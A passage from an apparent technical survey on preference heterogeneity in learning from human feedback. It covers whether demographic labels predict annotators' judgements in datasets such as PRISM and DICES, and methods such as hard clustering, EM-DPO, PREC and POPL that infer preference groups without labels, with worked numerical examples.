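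Expertise is harder to separate from values in the psychiatrists' ratings of boundaries. Frequent reminders that a chatbot is not a professional may reduce over-reliance, but they may also drive away people who have no other support, as Jafari and colleagues note. A trial could measure both effects, and psychiatrists are well placed to interpret it. But they don't learn from their training how many isolated users it is acceptable to lose to protect others from over-reliance. Patients and caregivers have at least as strong a claim to decide that.

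## Do recorded labels such as country or profession match how people judge?

A developer who wants patients to have a say in a medical chatbot could record who is a patient and fit one reward function to all the patients. The label "patient" helps predict a person's judgements only if patients judge more like each other than like everyone else. Even when two groups differ clearly on average, people within each group can disagree with each other almost as much as people in the whole population do.

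### Variation between groups and within them

Suppose equal numbers of doctors and patients rate a blunt and a tactful explanation of the same diagnosis from 0 to 100. For each person, we record how many more points the blunt version gets. Taking a difference removes the effect of anyone being strict about everything. For person $j$ in group $g$, the difference is

$$s = \mu + a_g + b_j + e.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_g$ is the gap between the group's average and $\mu$, and $b_j$ is the gap between the person's own average and the group's. The last term, $e$, is the variation when the same person judges similar pairs. If these parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up:

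$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(a)}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(b)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}_{\text{within groups}}.$$

The between-group share, $\mathrm{Var}(a)/\mathrm{Var}(s)$, is called $\eta^2$ (eta squared).

Suppose doctors average +5 and patients −5, so the between-group variance is 25. The variance within each group is 400, of which 300 comes from lasting differences between people and 100 from $e$. With 200 people in each group, the 10-point gap is five times its standard error, which is strong evidence that doctors and patients differ on average. Yet group membership explains only 25/425 of the total variance, so $\eta^2$ is 5.9%. The table shows how well we could predict a new judgement, assuming normal distributions.

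| What we know about the person | Typical error in points | Correct guesses of the preferred version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.6 | 50% |
| Doctor or patient | 20.0 | 60% |
| One earlier judgement of a similar pair | 13.3 | 78% |
| One earlier judgement, and doctor or patient | 13.2 | 78% |
| The person's own long-run average | 10.0 | 84% |

One earlier judgement from a person helps predict their other judgements far more than a label such as country or profession does, and once we have it, the label adds almost nothing. The label is most useful for people who have not judged anything yet. A good test therefore compares predictions made with the label, with the person's identity, and with neither, and it includes people for whom the model has no earlier judgements.

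The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a group's average describes each of its members. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on offensive language. White annotators may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but that doesn't make it true of every white annotator.

### Real labels against shuffled ones

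Orlikowski and colleagues started with a model that has a separate output for each of 5,002 American annotators, who had judged whether online comments were toxic. They then added a layer shared by everyone of the same gender, age band, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly shuffled people among the groups, keeping group sizes the same.

They scored the predictions by macro-average F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight. For men, the score was 68.0 without group layers, 67.7 with the real groups and 67.6 with the shuffled ones. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. No difference was statistically significant for any group. But every annotator had already supplied at least 20 judgements, so the experiment tested only whether a label improves predictions when a person's own record is available. As in the doctors' example,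 a label could add nothing for these annotators and still help predict the judgements of new ones.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested newcomers. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The safety ratings come from DICES, a dataset in which 104 people gave 36,050 ratings of 350 chatbot conversations. Almost everyone rated every conversation, so their differences can't come from having seen different material.

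The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to predict each person's rating. The model received the text either alone or with the person's age, gender, race and education, an identification number for the person, or both. For new texts rated by annotators who were in the training data, the four traits improved predictions somewhat. The identification number improved them much more, and adding the traits to it made no substantial difference. For annotators who weren't in the training data, the traits gave a negligible improvement over the text alone.

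This is puzzling, because traits that help with known people should also help with new ones. To explain it, Orlikowski and colleagues separated annotators with a unique combination of traits from those who shared theirs with others. The gains were large for the first group and small or absent for the second. The model had apparently used rare profiles to identify individual annotators, and had learned little about how age or race relates to judgement.

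The evidence is mixed. In 2023, Eve Fleisig and two colleagues found that demographic traits improved predictions of individual ratings, while identification numbers made them worse than using the text alone. Labels also seem to matter more when the text concerns the group itself. Earlier research found that LGBTQ annotators tend to rate homophobic content as more toxic than others do. General collections of comments or emails contain few such cases, so an overall average can hide this effect. All the annotators in both of the Orlikowski experiments were in the United States, so their results can't show whether country matters.

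### Country and other traits in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. Some models' rankings differed a lot by region. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, for example, ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall. But rankings based on random samples of 100 participants also varied widely, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

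People in different groups also asked about different things. After the researchers controlled for conversation type, 11% of the coefficients linking personal traits to topics were significant at the 1% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people in any other region. A regional difference in ratings may therefore partly reflect a difference in questions. The two are hard to separate in PRISM because usually only one person rated the answers to a given prompt.

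Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English explain how generously PRISM participants rate (their offsets) and how widely they spread their ratings (their slopes). Of the twelve possible links, only the one between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple testing, and gender explained 1.8% of the variance in offsets. With two groups of equal size, that would be a gap of about 3 points on the 100-point scale, while the standard deviation of offsets across people is about 11 points.

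Random error in the offsets is unlikely to explain such a low figure. Participants gave about 49 ratings each on average, so by a rough calculation error accounts for only a tenth of the variance. The larger limitation is that offsets and slopes don't show which of two answers someone prefers.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested personalisation on the people it was meant for. They brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. Given one answer from each, participants chose the ordinary Llama model's answer 22.0% of the time and that of a model further trained on everyone's pooled PRISM feedback 28.5% of the time. They chose the answer from a third model, which had similar training but also learned a representation of each participant, 31.8% of the time. They chose the answer from the fourth, which received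 a written description of the participant in its instructions, 17.7% of the time.

Chatbots given a written description with only demographic facts received an average rating of 52 out of 100, while those also given a summary of the person's past preferences received 59. The individually trained model received 65. The prompted models also wrote shorter answers, and participants tended to prefer longer ones, so these ratings don't show that demographic facts mislead a chatbot. After adjustment for length, the prompted models were no longer significantly less likely to be chosen than the ordinary one. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that the demographic descriptions helped.

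Learning about individuals didn't help much either. The individually trained model's average rating was only 1.5 points above the pooled model's. Eldagla and colleagues similarly found that a reward fitted to a PRISM participant predicted that person's choices no better than one fitted to a stranger. Labels may predict poorly in PRISM partly because its comparisons show few lasting differences of any kind between people.

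### Differences that the answers on offer cannot reveal

One reason may be that the answers were too similar. For example, some people struggling with a loss would want a chatbot's reply to draw on their faith and others would want a secular reply, but all the candidate replies may be secular. This example comes from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which examines how common the problem is.

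A survey covered 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and picked one of four answers to each. Three of the four were chosen to differ in values, one at each end of a scale and one in the middle. The main scales, taken from research on the World Values Survey, run from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

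In every country, people's average positions clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. Knowing that someone is Italian or Indian therefore leaves much uncertainty about their values. The 21 language models that Zhang and colleagues tested varied far less. In English, all of them gave answers that were almost always secular and self-expressive, a combination that matched only 41% of people's positions. Only 15% of sets of four answers sampled in the usual way included a traditional one.

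Zhang and colleagues then tested whether such answers could teach a model to prefer one end of a scale. They fine-tuned models on GPT-4o's choices of which answer better fitted a given value, such as traditional. Models trained on PRISM's original answers beat the untrained model on that value only about as often as chance would predict. Models trained on sets of four deliberately varied answers, which a model had written together, beat it around 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o labelled both datasets in the same way, so inconsistent human choices can't explain the difference.

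Weak results for labels in PRISM are therefore poor evidence that groups share the same values. The problem does not affect the Orlikowski experiments in the same way, since most of their material was tweets, comments and emails written by people.

Zhang and colleagues used the varied-answer method to collect Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can separate disagreement between groups from disagreement within them. More varied answers may not be enough, though, since Eldagla and colleagues found almost no benefit from individual weights in this dataset either.

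### Grouping people by preference first

Another way to test labels is to group people by their choices and then see who is in each group. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (Yokota and Nakao, 2025) did this with 837 people in the United States. Each participant made 20 choices between two invented hiring models, after seeing which of ten job applicants each model expected to be hired. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each person valued seven measures of accuracy and fairness. A standard clustering method then produced five groups.

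The two largest clusters, with 377 and 368 people, contained 89% of the sample. People in one valued specificity (the share of unsuccessful applicants whose failure the model correctly predicts) but gave little importance to precision (the share of the model's predicted hires who were actually hired). People in the other had the opposite priorities. Neither group had strong views on fairness measures.

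Yokota and Nakao compared clusters with demographic labels using lift, which is a trait's share of a cluster divided by its share of the whole sample. A lift of 1 means no association. In the two large clusters, the lifts for every trait, including income, race and politics, lay between 0.84 and 1.08. For example, employers, who might be expected to want different things from a hiring system than employees do, made up 55.4% of one cluster and 51.4% of the other, compared with 52.9% of the whole sample.

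Stronger associations appeared only in the other three clusters, which had 41, 29 and 22 people and did have distinct views on fairness. In the smallest, 64% of people had high incomes, compared with 33% of the whole sample. Some other figures depend on very few people. For example, non-white participants had a lift of 1.65 in the smallest cluster because it included four of them, where about 2.4 would be expected. Yokota and Nakao treated lifts below 0.75 or above 1.25 as notable, and they advise caution about this cluster.

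The clusters are also uncertain, so their weak match with the labels may come partly from poor measurement. Twenty choices are few for estimating seven values per person, and putting people in the wrong cluster pushes lifts towards 1. Specificity and precision both fall when a model wrongly predicts that someone will be hired, so it is hard to tell from the choices which of the two a person values. If the estimate for one is too high, the estimate for the other will tend to be too low, which could produce two mirror-image clusters even if everyone had the same priorities. The sample was also unusual, as 89% of participants were white and 95% reported having developed a machine-learning model.

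Grouping people by behaviour can still improve predictions. In a test on PRISM that held out whole conversations, Raj's correction for each person reduced the typical error by 5.9%. P-GenRM, a method that learns typical user profiles from behaviour, reduced it by 8.1%. But these profiles may not match any identity that people recognise. The 377 people who value specificity over precision don't know that they form a group, so they can't complain as a group that a developer ignored them or choose someone to speak for them, as patients can.

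### Why record labels that predict poorly?

Developers need labels to check a model's accuracy for each group, as recommended earlier. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps these figures still predicts the overall 50-50 split perfectly. They consider labels most defensible for this kind of checking and for defining whose preferences a system should reflect, but they warn against assuming that a group has a single viewpoint.

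The original PRISM experiments also show that the choice of participants matters. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly had a sample of participants choose their highest-rated model, then measured how well it suited other people. In the United States, models chosen by 100 men were generally worse for the whole population than those chosen by a representative sample of 100 people. Models chosen by 100 white people appeared slightly better for the population as a whole but worse for non-white people, a difference that the overall average hides.

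People may also be owed a say in a system that affects them, even if their group membership predicts little about how they judge. Kirk and colleagues describe participation as potentially valuable in itself, as a matter of justice. Coyne's idea of annotators with authority, from the previous section, gives a similar reason to include patients on a panel about medical chatbots. Wide disagreement among patients doesn't weaken this claim, but it means the panel needs several of them, because one patient can't speak for the rest.

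Collecting labels can create privacy risks for the people they describe. If a model can recognise an annotator by age, gender, race and education, someone who knows those facts may be able to find that person's answers in a published dataset. PRISM replaces names with codes and forbids attempts to identify participants, but acknowledges that privacy risks remain, especially since many conversations are sensitive. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues asked participants how acceptable they found different ways of personalising a chatbot. Methods that rely on people's own ratings or stated preferences averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from demographics, chat history or similar information averaged 53.

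Labels are also often incomplete. PRISM lets people answer "prefer not to say", and Raj counts 1,391 of its 1,500 participants as having complete demographic information. If people who withhold a trait judge differently from those who disclose it, estimates for the labelled groups will be biased. Some groups are too small to measure well. The toxicity data included only 23 non-binary annotators among 5,002, and their scores varied by 6 to 7 points between runs. HelpSteer2, another public dataset used to train reward models, does not include which annotator gave which rating, so researchers cannot check for differences between groups or individuals.

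## How are groups inferred when no labels were recorded?

Suppose the cooking website never asked its readers whether they were parents or hobby cooks. It could sort them by checking which group's tastes better predict each reader's choices, but it doesn't know those tastes. To learn them, it would have to fit a reward function to each group's choices, which requires the readers to be sorted already. The usual solution is to guess either the groupings or the tastes, use the guess to estimate the other, and alternate between the two until the results stop changing.

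Most methods that infer groups without labels require a record of which comparisons came from the same person, but no other information about that person. A preference for quick recipes, for example, can show up as a pattern across 30 choices by the same person, but a single choice of a quick recipe could come from anybody.

### Sorting people and refitting

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, use hard clustering, in which each person belongs wholly to one group. With $N$ people, $n$ comparisons from each and $K$ groups, they look for the reward functions $r_1,\dots,r_K$ that maximise

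$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{k}\;\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P_{r_k}(c_{ij}),$$

where $c_{ij}$ is person $i$'s choice in comparison $j$ and $P_{r_k}(c_{ij})$ is its probability under reward $r_k$. The maximum over $k$ puts each person in the group whose reward best predicts their choices.

Groups and rewards can be estimated by alternating between two steps. The first holds the rewards fixed and finds each person's group, which is easy. The second holds the groups fixed and fits each reward in the ordinary way. Neither step can lower the sum, so the process eventually converges, though not always to the best solution.

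Park and colleagues also give a version that trains policies directly with DPO. It first picks $K$ people at random and trains one policy on each person's comparisons. In every later round, it draws $K$ people at random, assigns each to the policy that best predicts their choices, and trains the policies a little further on the people just drawn. At the end, it assigns everyone to a policy in the same way.

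Clustered reward models with two groups predicted held-out choices significantly better than one pooled model when Llama 3 8B was the underlying model. This test used the five most active workers in a public dataset of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. But each worker had supplied 5,373 training comparisons, far more than annotators usually give, and clustering is much less necessary with that much data per worker.

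In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used more workers from the same dataset. They learned a list of 16 numbers for each of 21 workers, divided the workers into two groups by those numbers, and trained a reward model for each group. The pooled model picked the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, and the two group models picked it 53.2% and 52.7% of the time.

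This is weak evidence for clustering. All three models did little better than guessing, and the pooled model's score covers all 21 workers, so we can't tell how well it would have done on each group. The groups also may not reflect taste. The strongest similarity that Shashidhar and colleagues list between two workers' numbers is 0.45, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among 21 random lists of 16 numbers, about 15 of the 210 pairs would have a similarity of at least 0.45 or at most −0.45.

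### Sorting people by probability

Hard clustering assigns each person entirely to the group that fits best, even if another fits almost as well. Expectation-maximisation (EM) instead divides each person between the groups in proportion to the probability that they belong to each one. Dawid and Skene used EM to estimate doctors' error rates when the patients' true conditions were unknown. Here, the unknown is each annotator's group.

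*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) combines EM with DPO in a method called EM-DPO, which trains one policy $\pi_k$ for each type and estimates the share $\eta_k$ of people who belong to that type. Under type $k$, the probability of each choice, $P_k$, is the one DPO would give it with $\pi_k$ as the policy.

The expectation step, or E-step, holds the policies and shares fixed and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that person $i$ belongs to type $k$:

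$$\gamma_{ik}=\frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(c_{ij})}{\sum_{\ell}\eta_\ell\prod_j P_\ell(c_{ij})}.$$

The maximisation step, or M-step, holds these probabilities fixed and updates the shares and policies:

$$\eta_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\gamma_{ik},\qquad \pi_k=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_i\gamma_{ik}\sum_j\log P_\pi(c_{ij}).$$

The second formula is ordinary DPO, except that each person's comparisons count in proportion to $\gamma_{ik}$. The two steps then repeat.

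Suppose someone makes three choices. Under type 1 their probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and under type 2 they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.336 and 0.060, so the choices are 5.6 times as probable under type 1. If the types are equally common, the probability of type 1 is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.336}{0.5\times0.336+0.5\times0.060}\approx0.85.$$

If type 1 makes up only 20% of people, it is

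$$\frac{0.2\times0.336}{0.2\times0.336+0.8\times0.060}\approx0.58.$$

In the second case, the person's comparisons count 58% towards the first policy and 42% towards the second. Park and colleagues' rule doesn't depend on how common the types are, so it would assign the person entirely to type 1 in both cases.

Methods called EM can use hard rather than soft assignment. For example, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes an "EM algorithm" whose E-step puts each person in a single cluster.

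### Placing a newcomer

The E-step can also assign someone who arrives after training to a group. The developer keeps the policies and shares fixed, asks the newcomer for a few comparisons and calculates $\gamma$. Three choices like those above would leave considerable doubt. If type 1 makes up 20% of people, the newcomer's choices must be 76 times as probable under type 1 as under type 2 for the developer to be 95% certain that the newcomer is type 1.

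The number of comparisons needed to identify a newcomer's type depends on the questions. If type 1 picks the first answer 80% of the time and type 2 picks it 40% of the time, a newcomer of type 1 needs about 13 comparisons on average. If the rates are 90% and 10%, about three are enough. Comparisons in which both types pick each answer equally often don't help, so a developer should ask newcomers about the answers that divide the types most.

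The probabilities in $\gamma$ always add up to one, even for a newcomer who belongs to none of the types. Suppose a newcomer makes three choices that have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.25 under type 1 and 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10 under type 2. If the types are equally common, the E-step gives type 1 a probability of 97%, even though type 1 predicted every choice worse than a coin toss would have. A developer should therefore also check how well the chosen type predicts the newcomer's choices, and collect more comparisons if it predicts them badly.

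### EM-DPO on polls from four countries

Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of questions from international opinion polls. They simulated 1,500 people for training, of whom 15% were from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each person answered 32 questions by drawing an answer at random from their country's poll results, so 84% of simulated Mexicans, for example, would support using the army against drug traffickers. For each question, a second answer was picked at random and treated as rejected.

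EM-DPO was trained without country labels. It produced four policies, each starting from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. For each country, the researchers reported the policy with the highest reward margin, which is the average difference in implied reward between chosen and rejected answers. They compared EM-DPO with DPO trained on everyone, DPO trained on groups found by k-means (a standard method for clustering similar points), and DPO trained separately for each true country. The last column below is the plain average over the four countries.

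| Training | Margin, Britain | Margin, Indonesia | Margin, Mexico | Margin, Pakistan | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 0.61 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 73.0% |
| k-means groups | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.31 | 1.16 | 73.3% |
| EM-DPO | 0.85 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 73.5% |
| True country labels | 0.73 | 1.30 | 1.23 | 1.18 | 74.0% |

EM-DPO produced larger margins than training on the true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it found further structure within the countries, but the simulation contains none, because simulated people from the same country draw their answers from the same poll results and have no lasting differences in taste. The larger margins must have another cause, possibly the length of training, since EM-DPO ran for five rounds and margins often grow as DPO training continues.

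A larger margin is also not necessarily better, because doubling every implied reward would double the margin without changing which answer any policy prefers. Accuracy is easier to interpret, and the four methods were within one percentage point of each other. Even knowing everyone's country improved accuracy by only one percentage point over ignoring it, so EM-DPO had little accuracy to gain on these data. The experiment does show that EM-DPO can train several policies without labels and lose little accuracy. In the same paper, Chidambaram and colleagues prove a result about when binary comparisons can reveal hidden types, and combine the policies into one by limiting the largest regret.

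### What changes when the types share objectives

EM-DPO trains a separate policy for each type, so a small type's policy is learned entirely from the few people in it. Under the shared-objectives assumption, only the weights $w_k$ are specific to type $k$. The E-step stays the same. In the M-step, $w_k$ depends mainly on people who probably belong to type $k$, but everyone's comparisons help to estimate the objective rewards.

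Suppose a type has ten members who made 30 comparisons each. Their 300 comparisons are far too few to fit a separate reward with 1,000 parameters. With two shared objectives, the type has only one free weight, and 300 comparisons can be enough to estimate it if the compared answers differ clearly on the objectives.

Sharing objectives across groups doesn't make it easier to tell which group someone belongs to. In the earlier example, a group with weights (0.8, 0.2) on helpfulness and harmlessness picks answer X over Y 55.5% of the time, and a group with weights (0.3, 0.7) picks it 44.3% of the time. Both rates are so close to even that it takes about 120 comparisons on average to become 95% sure that someone belongs to the first group. If all the reward differences were ten times as large, about two comparisons would be enough.

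The assumption can also hide a real type. The E-step assigns people with an unusual view of harm to whichever weights fit them best, even if the fit is poor. As with recorded groups, comparisons on harm alone would help to reveal the mistake.

Park and colleagues' theoretical version of hard clustering shares less than this. It learns features from everyone's comparisons, freezes them, and then fits a few coefficients for each group. The features are unnamed and the coefficients can be negative, but each new group still adds only a few parameters.

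### Thirty simulated robot users

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces PREC, a robotics method that shares features in a similar way. It is designed for companies that can't check a separate policy for every customer. In the United States, for example, medical powered exoskeletons need software validation and clinical evaluation. The company therefore chooses a small number of groups in advance and trains one policy for each.

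PREC first trains a network to predict how each action will change the robot's state. This requires no human feedback, so errors in the feedback can't affect it. The developer then freezes this network and adds a small reward network for each group. Users watch short clips and mark each one as good or bad, instead of comparing two clips. The E-step assigns each user to the most probable group, and the M-step trains each group's reward network.

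If a group has only two members, its network may overfit to their few answers. To prevent this, Kim and colleagues give every user a small weight in every other group:

$$\omega_{ik}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if user } i \text{ is in group } k,\\ 0.05 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They call this leaky EM and prove that alternating the two steps never decreases a lower bound on the likelihood if the assumed group sizes stay fixed.

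Kim and colleagues tested their clustering with 30 scripted users, who each marked 50 clips of one of four simulated robots. Each user had hidden weights on three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, and called a clip good if its weighted score was above 0.5. Kim and colleagues then checked whether users in the same group had similar hidden weights, using the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when users are much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

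| Method | Two groups | Three groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Estimate each user's weights, then cluster | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The method in the middle row had an advantage over PREC because it was given the three true qualities. But it fits each user separately before looking for groups, so errors in the individual estimates carry over into the grouping. PREC combines information from similar users' answers while it forms the groups. This made little difference with two groups but a large difference with five.

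In a second test, Kim and colleagues had each user mark 50 or 100 clips, depending on the robot, and measured how well the resulting policies satisfied the users. With three or five groups, PREC did better than both one pooled policy and a separate policy for each user. This was true of average satisfaction, the average for the worst-off 30%, and the geometric mean, which penalises inequality. The results were broadly similar when they altered 16% or 28% of the answers.

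Without the leak, the worst-off 30% of users were less satisfied on all four robots. On the two-legged walker, their average fell from 0.48 to 0.36. But the same leak could let outsiders outweigh a small group in a larger population. In a group of two among 30 users, the two members have a combined weight of 2 and the 28 outsiders 1.4. In a group of ten among 1,000 users, the 990 outsiders would have a combined weight of 49.5, or 83% of the total. A developer with many users would need a much smaller leak.

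The scripted users also suit the method because they differ only in how they weight the same three qualities. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people and physical robots for future work.

### Giving each person a position instead of a type

People's tastes may vary gradually instead of falling into a few types. A reader who cares equally about speed and flavour is neither a typical parent nor a typical hobby cook. EM can give this reader a $\gamma$ of 50% for each type, but $\gamma$ measures uncertainty about which type the reader belongs to. With more comparisons, that uncertainty will usually disappear and the model will assign the reader to one type, even though neither fits.

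Variational preference learning, introduced in 2024, instead gives each person a position $z$ in a continuous space. A network reads the person's comparisons $D_i$ and outputs a probability distribution $q(z \mid D_i)$ over positions. The reward then depends on both the answer and the position. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_i)}\Big[\sum_j\log P(c_{ij}\mid z)\Big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

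summed over people. The first term rewards positions that predict the person's choices. The second keeps the positions close to a common distribution $p(z)$, so that a person with few comparisons isn't placed far from everyone else without good evidence. A newcomer's comparisons go through the same network, with no further training.

PAL, also from 2024, lies between the two approaches. It learns a few prototype preferences and describes each person as a weighted average of them. The reader who likes speed and flavour equally could be half parent and half hobby cook, and more data would confirm that split rather than remove it.

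A developer can check whether individual positions are worth learning by removing them and seeing how much worse the predictions become, as Eldagla and colleagues did with personal weights. Similarly, a developer can check a mixture model by comparing its predictions with those of a single pooled model.

Continuous models don't sort people into types, but they have to learn more about each person. Kim and colleagues adapted variational preference learning, a method designed for language models, to their robots. It satisfied the scripted users less well than PREC did, which they attribute to each user giving too few answers to determine their position. Because the comparison used their own adaptation for robots, it doesn't show which approach is better for chatbots.

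When data are plentiful, however, theoretical bounds favor training a policy for each individual over clustering. Park and colleagues prove that, if everyone's reward depends on a common set of features, the shortfall of a policy trained for one individual decreases roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ comparisons per person. Their bound for hard clustering decreases only as $1/n^{1/4}$, and an error remains if members of the same group differ. The slower rate is partly due to the method of proof, which has to cover every possible way of sorting people into groups, so these bounds don't prove that clustering needs more data in practice.

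### Finding rewards without sorting anyone

Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, learn from preferences without sorting people into groups. Their method, POPL, can be used without knowing how many groups there are or which comparisons came from the same person. It treats every comparison as a separate objective, which a reward function satisfies if it ranks the chosen option higher. A reward function is Pareto-optimal if no other reward function satisfies all the same comparisons and at least one more.

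The method starts with a large set of random candidate reward functions and puts the comparisons in random order. It discards every candidate that fails the first comparison, then every remaining candidate that fails the second, and so on until one is left or the comparisons run out. If all the remaining candidates fail a comparison, it skips that comparison. The method repeats this procedure, called lexicase selection, with new random orders to choose a set of candidates. It then makes small random changes to the chosen candidates and selects again.

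Suppose some comparisons reward helpfulness and others reward harmlessness, and no candidate satisfies them all. An order that begins with several harmlessness comparisons will favour a cautious candidate, and another order will favour a helpful one, so the final set can contain both. The developer then asks a new user for a few comparisons and picks the candidate that satisfies the most of them.

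In a simple simulation, each option had a number $a$. Half the people valued an option at $a$ if it was below 0.8 and at $2a$ otherwise. The other half gave options of 0.8 or more a value of zero. Using extra comparisons from each half, equal to 2% of the training set, POPL picked a suitable reward function for both. A Bayesian method that assumes Bradley-Terry choices found one only for the first half. POPL also found policies for two groups who wanted a simulated agent to use different doors, while a method that trained many policies on everyone's comparisons produced policies that suited only one group.

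Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal if nobody makes mistakes. But a candidate that satisfies half of one group's comparisons and half of another's can also be Pareto-optimal, even though it represents no group. When people do make mistakes, POPL treats each mistake as another objective to satisfy, so a careless answer can help an unrepresentative candidate survive.

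Siththaranjan and colleagues' test mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. On this test, scoring answers by the average of POPL's reward functions reduced the share of pairs in which the harmful answer won from 25.1% for ordinary pooling to 17.6%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.1%. Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method predicts a range of rewards for each answer. With a cautious version that scores each answer near the bottom of its range, the harmful answer won in 13.4% of pairs, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%.

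However, that method cannot serve the groups separately. For example, it might learn that half of people love answer A and half love answer B, but not whether the same people love both. Each of POPL's candidates scores both answers, so the candidates can represent either case.

### How many groups?

Using more groups fits the members' tastes more closely but leaves fewer comparisons for each group. Park and colleagues' error bound includes both effects, since one part of the error grows with the number of groups, $K$, and the other shrinks. The bound is too loose to determine $K$, and the fit to the training data can't determine it either, because adding a group never makes the best achievable fit worse.

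Chidambaram and colleagues tried different numbers of groups on validation data drawn from each of the true groups. Accuracy showed no trend, but reward margins peaked at four groups or rose only slightly beyond four, so they chose four. This matches the four countries, but they also chose four for a second dataset built with only three types of person. A developer without labels couldn't build such a validation set, because it requires people from every group.

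Another approach is to let the data influence the number of clusters. *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data* (2026) uses a Dirichlet process, which doesn't fix that number in advance. Each person is more likely to join a cluster that already has many members, but there is always some chance of starting a new one. On film preferences from the MovieLens website, this model clearly found two clusters, whereas trying several fixed numbers gave an ambiguous answer. Its predictions were nearly the same as those of an ordinary two-cluster mixture, though, and both models gave the correct answer to a held-out comparison an average probability of 0.68.

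For a chatbot developer, the most useful test is how well each number of groups predicts comparisons that weren't used to assign people to groups. Repeating the procedure on artificial choices generated by one pooled reward model, where no groups exist, also helps. If two groups appear to improve prediction as much on the artificial data as on the real data, the improvement on the real data isn't evidence of two kinds of people.

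### Different starting points

EM can reach different answers from different starting points, and some starting points don't work at all. As written, EM-DPO starts with identical copies of the reference model and an equal share for each type. Every copy then gives each choice a probability of ½, so the E-step assigns everyone equally to all types. The M-step trains all the copies on the same data with the same weights, so they stay identical apart from chance differences in training.

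Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by starting from groups found with k-means. They acknowledge that EM is sensitive to its starting point and may stop at a solution that isn't the best. They suggest that demographic labels or a language model's judgements might provide better starting groups. If a developer uses labels only to form the starting groups, later rounds of EM can still move people whose choices don't match their label.

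It also helps to run the algorithm from several starting points and keep the solution that best predicts held-out choices. If two people share a group in one run but not in the next, the data are not enough to tell whether they belong together.

### How large groups absorb small ones

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people belong to type 1 and 950 to type 2, that each person answers the three questions in the worked example, and that we already know both types' choice probabilities. Park and colleagues' rule would assign about 35 of the type 1 people to the type 1 group. But it would also assign 247 type 2 people to that group, because 26% of type 2 would make choices that fit type 1 better. Only 12% of the group would then be type 1, and refitting would pull the group's reward towards the majority's taste.

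Hard clustering fails in the opposite way if it takes the types' sizes into account. Even the choices most typical of type 1 are only 5.6 times as probable under type 1 as under type 2, while type 2 is 19 times as common, so hard clustering would assign everyone to type 2.

Soft assignment avoids both errors in this example. The people whose choices fit type 1 best each get a 23% probability of belonging to it, and the whole population's probabilities of belonging to type 1 add up to about 50, which is the type's correct size. But this depends on having the right choice probabilities. When the algorithm must learn them too, a small type with few comparisons can still end up with a reward close to the majority's.

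Hard clustering improves only slowly as each person makes more comparisons. With 30 questions like these instead of three, the small group under Park and colleagues' rule would contain roughly 49 people of type 1 and 32 of type 2. A developer who suspects that a minority has been absorbed can look for people whose assigned group is a poor predictor of their choices, and check whether those people agree with each other.

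### Clusters that follow style or topic

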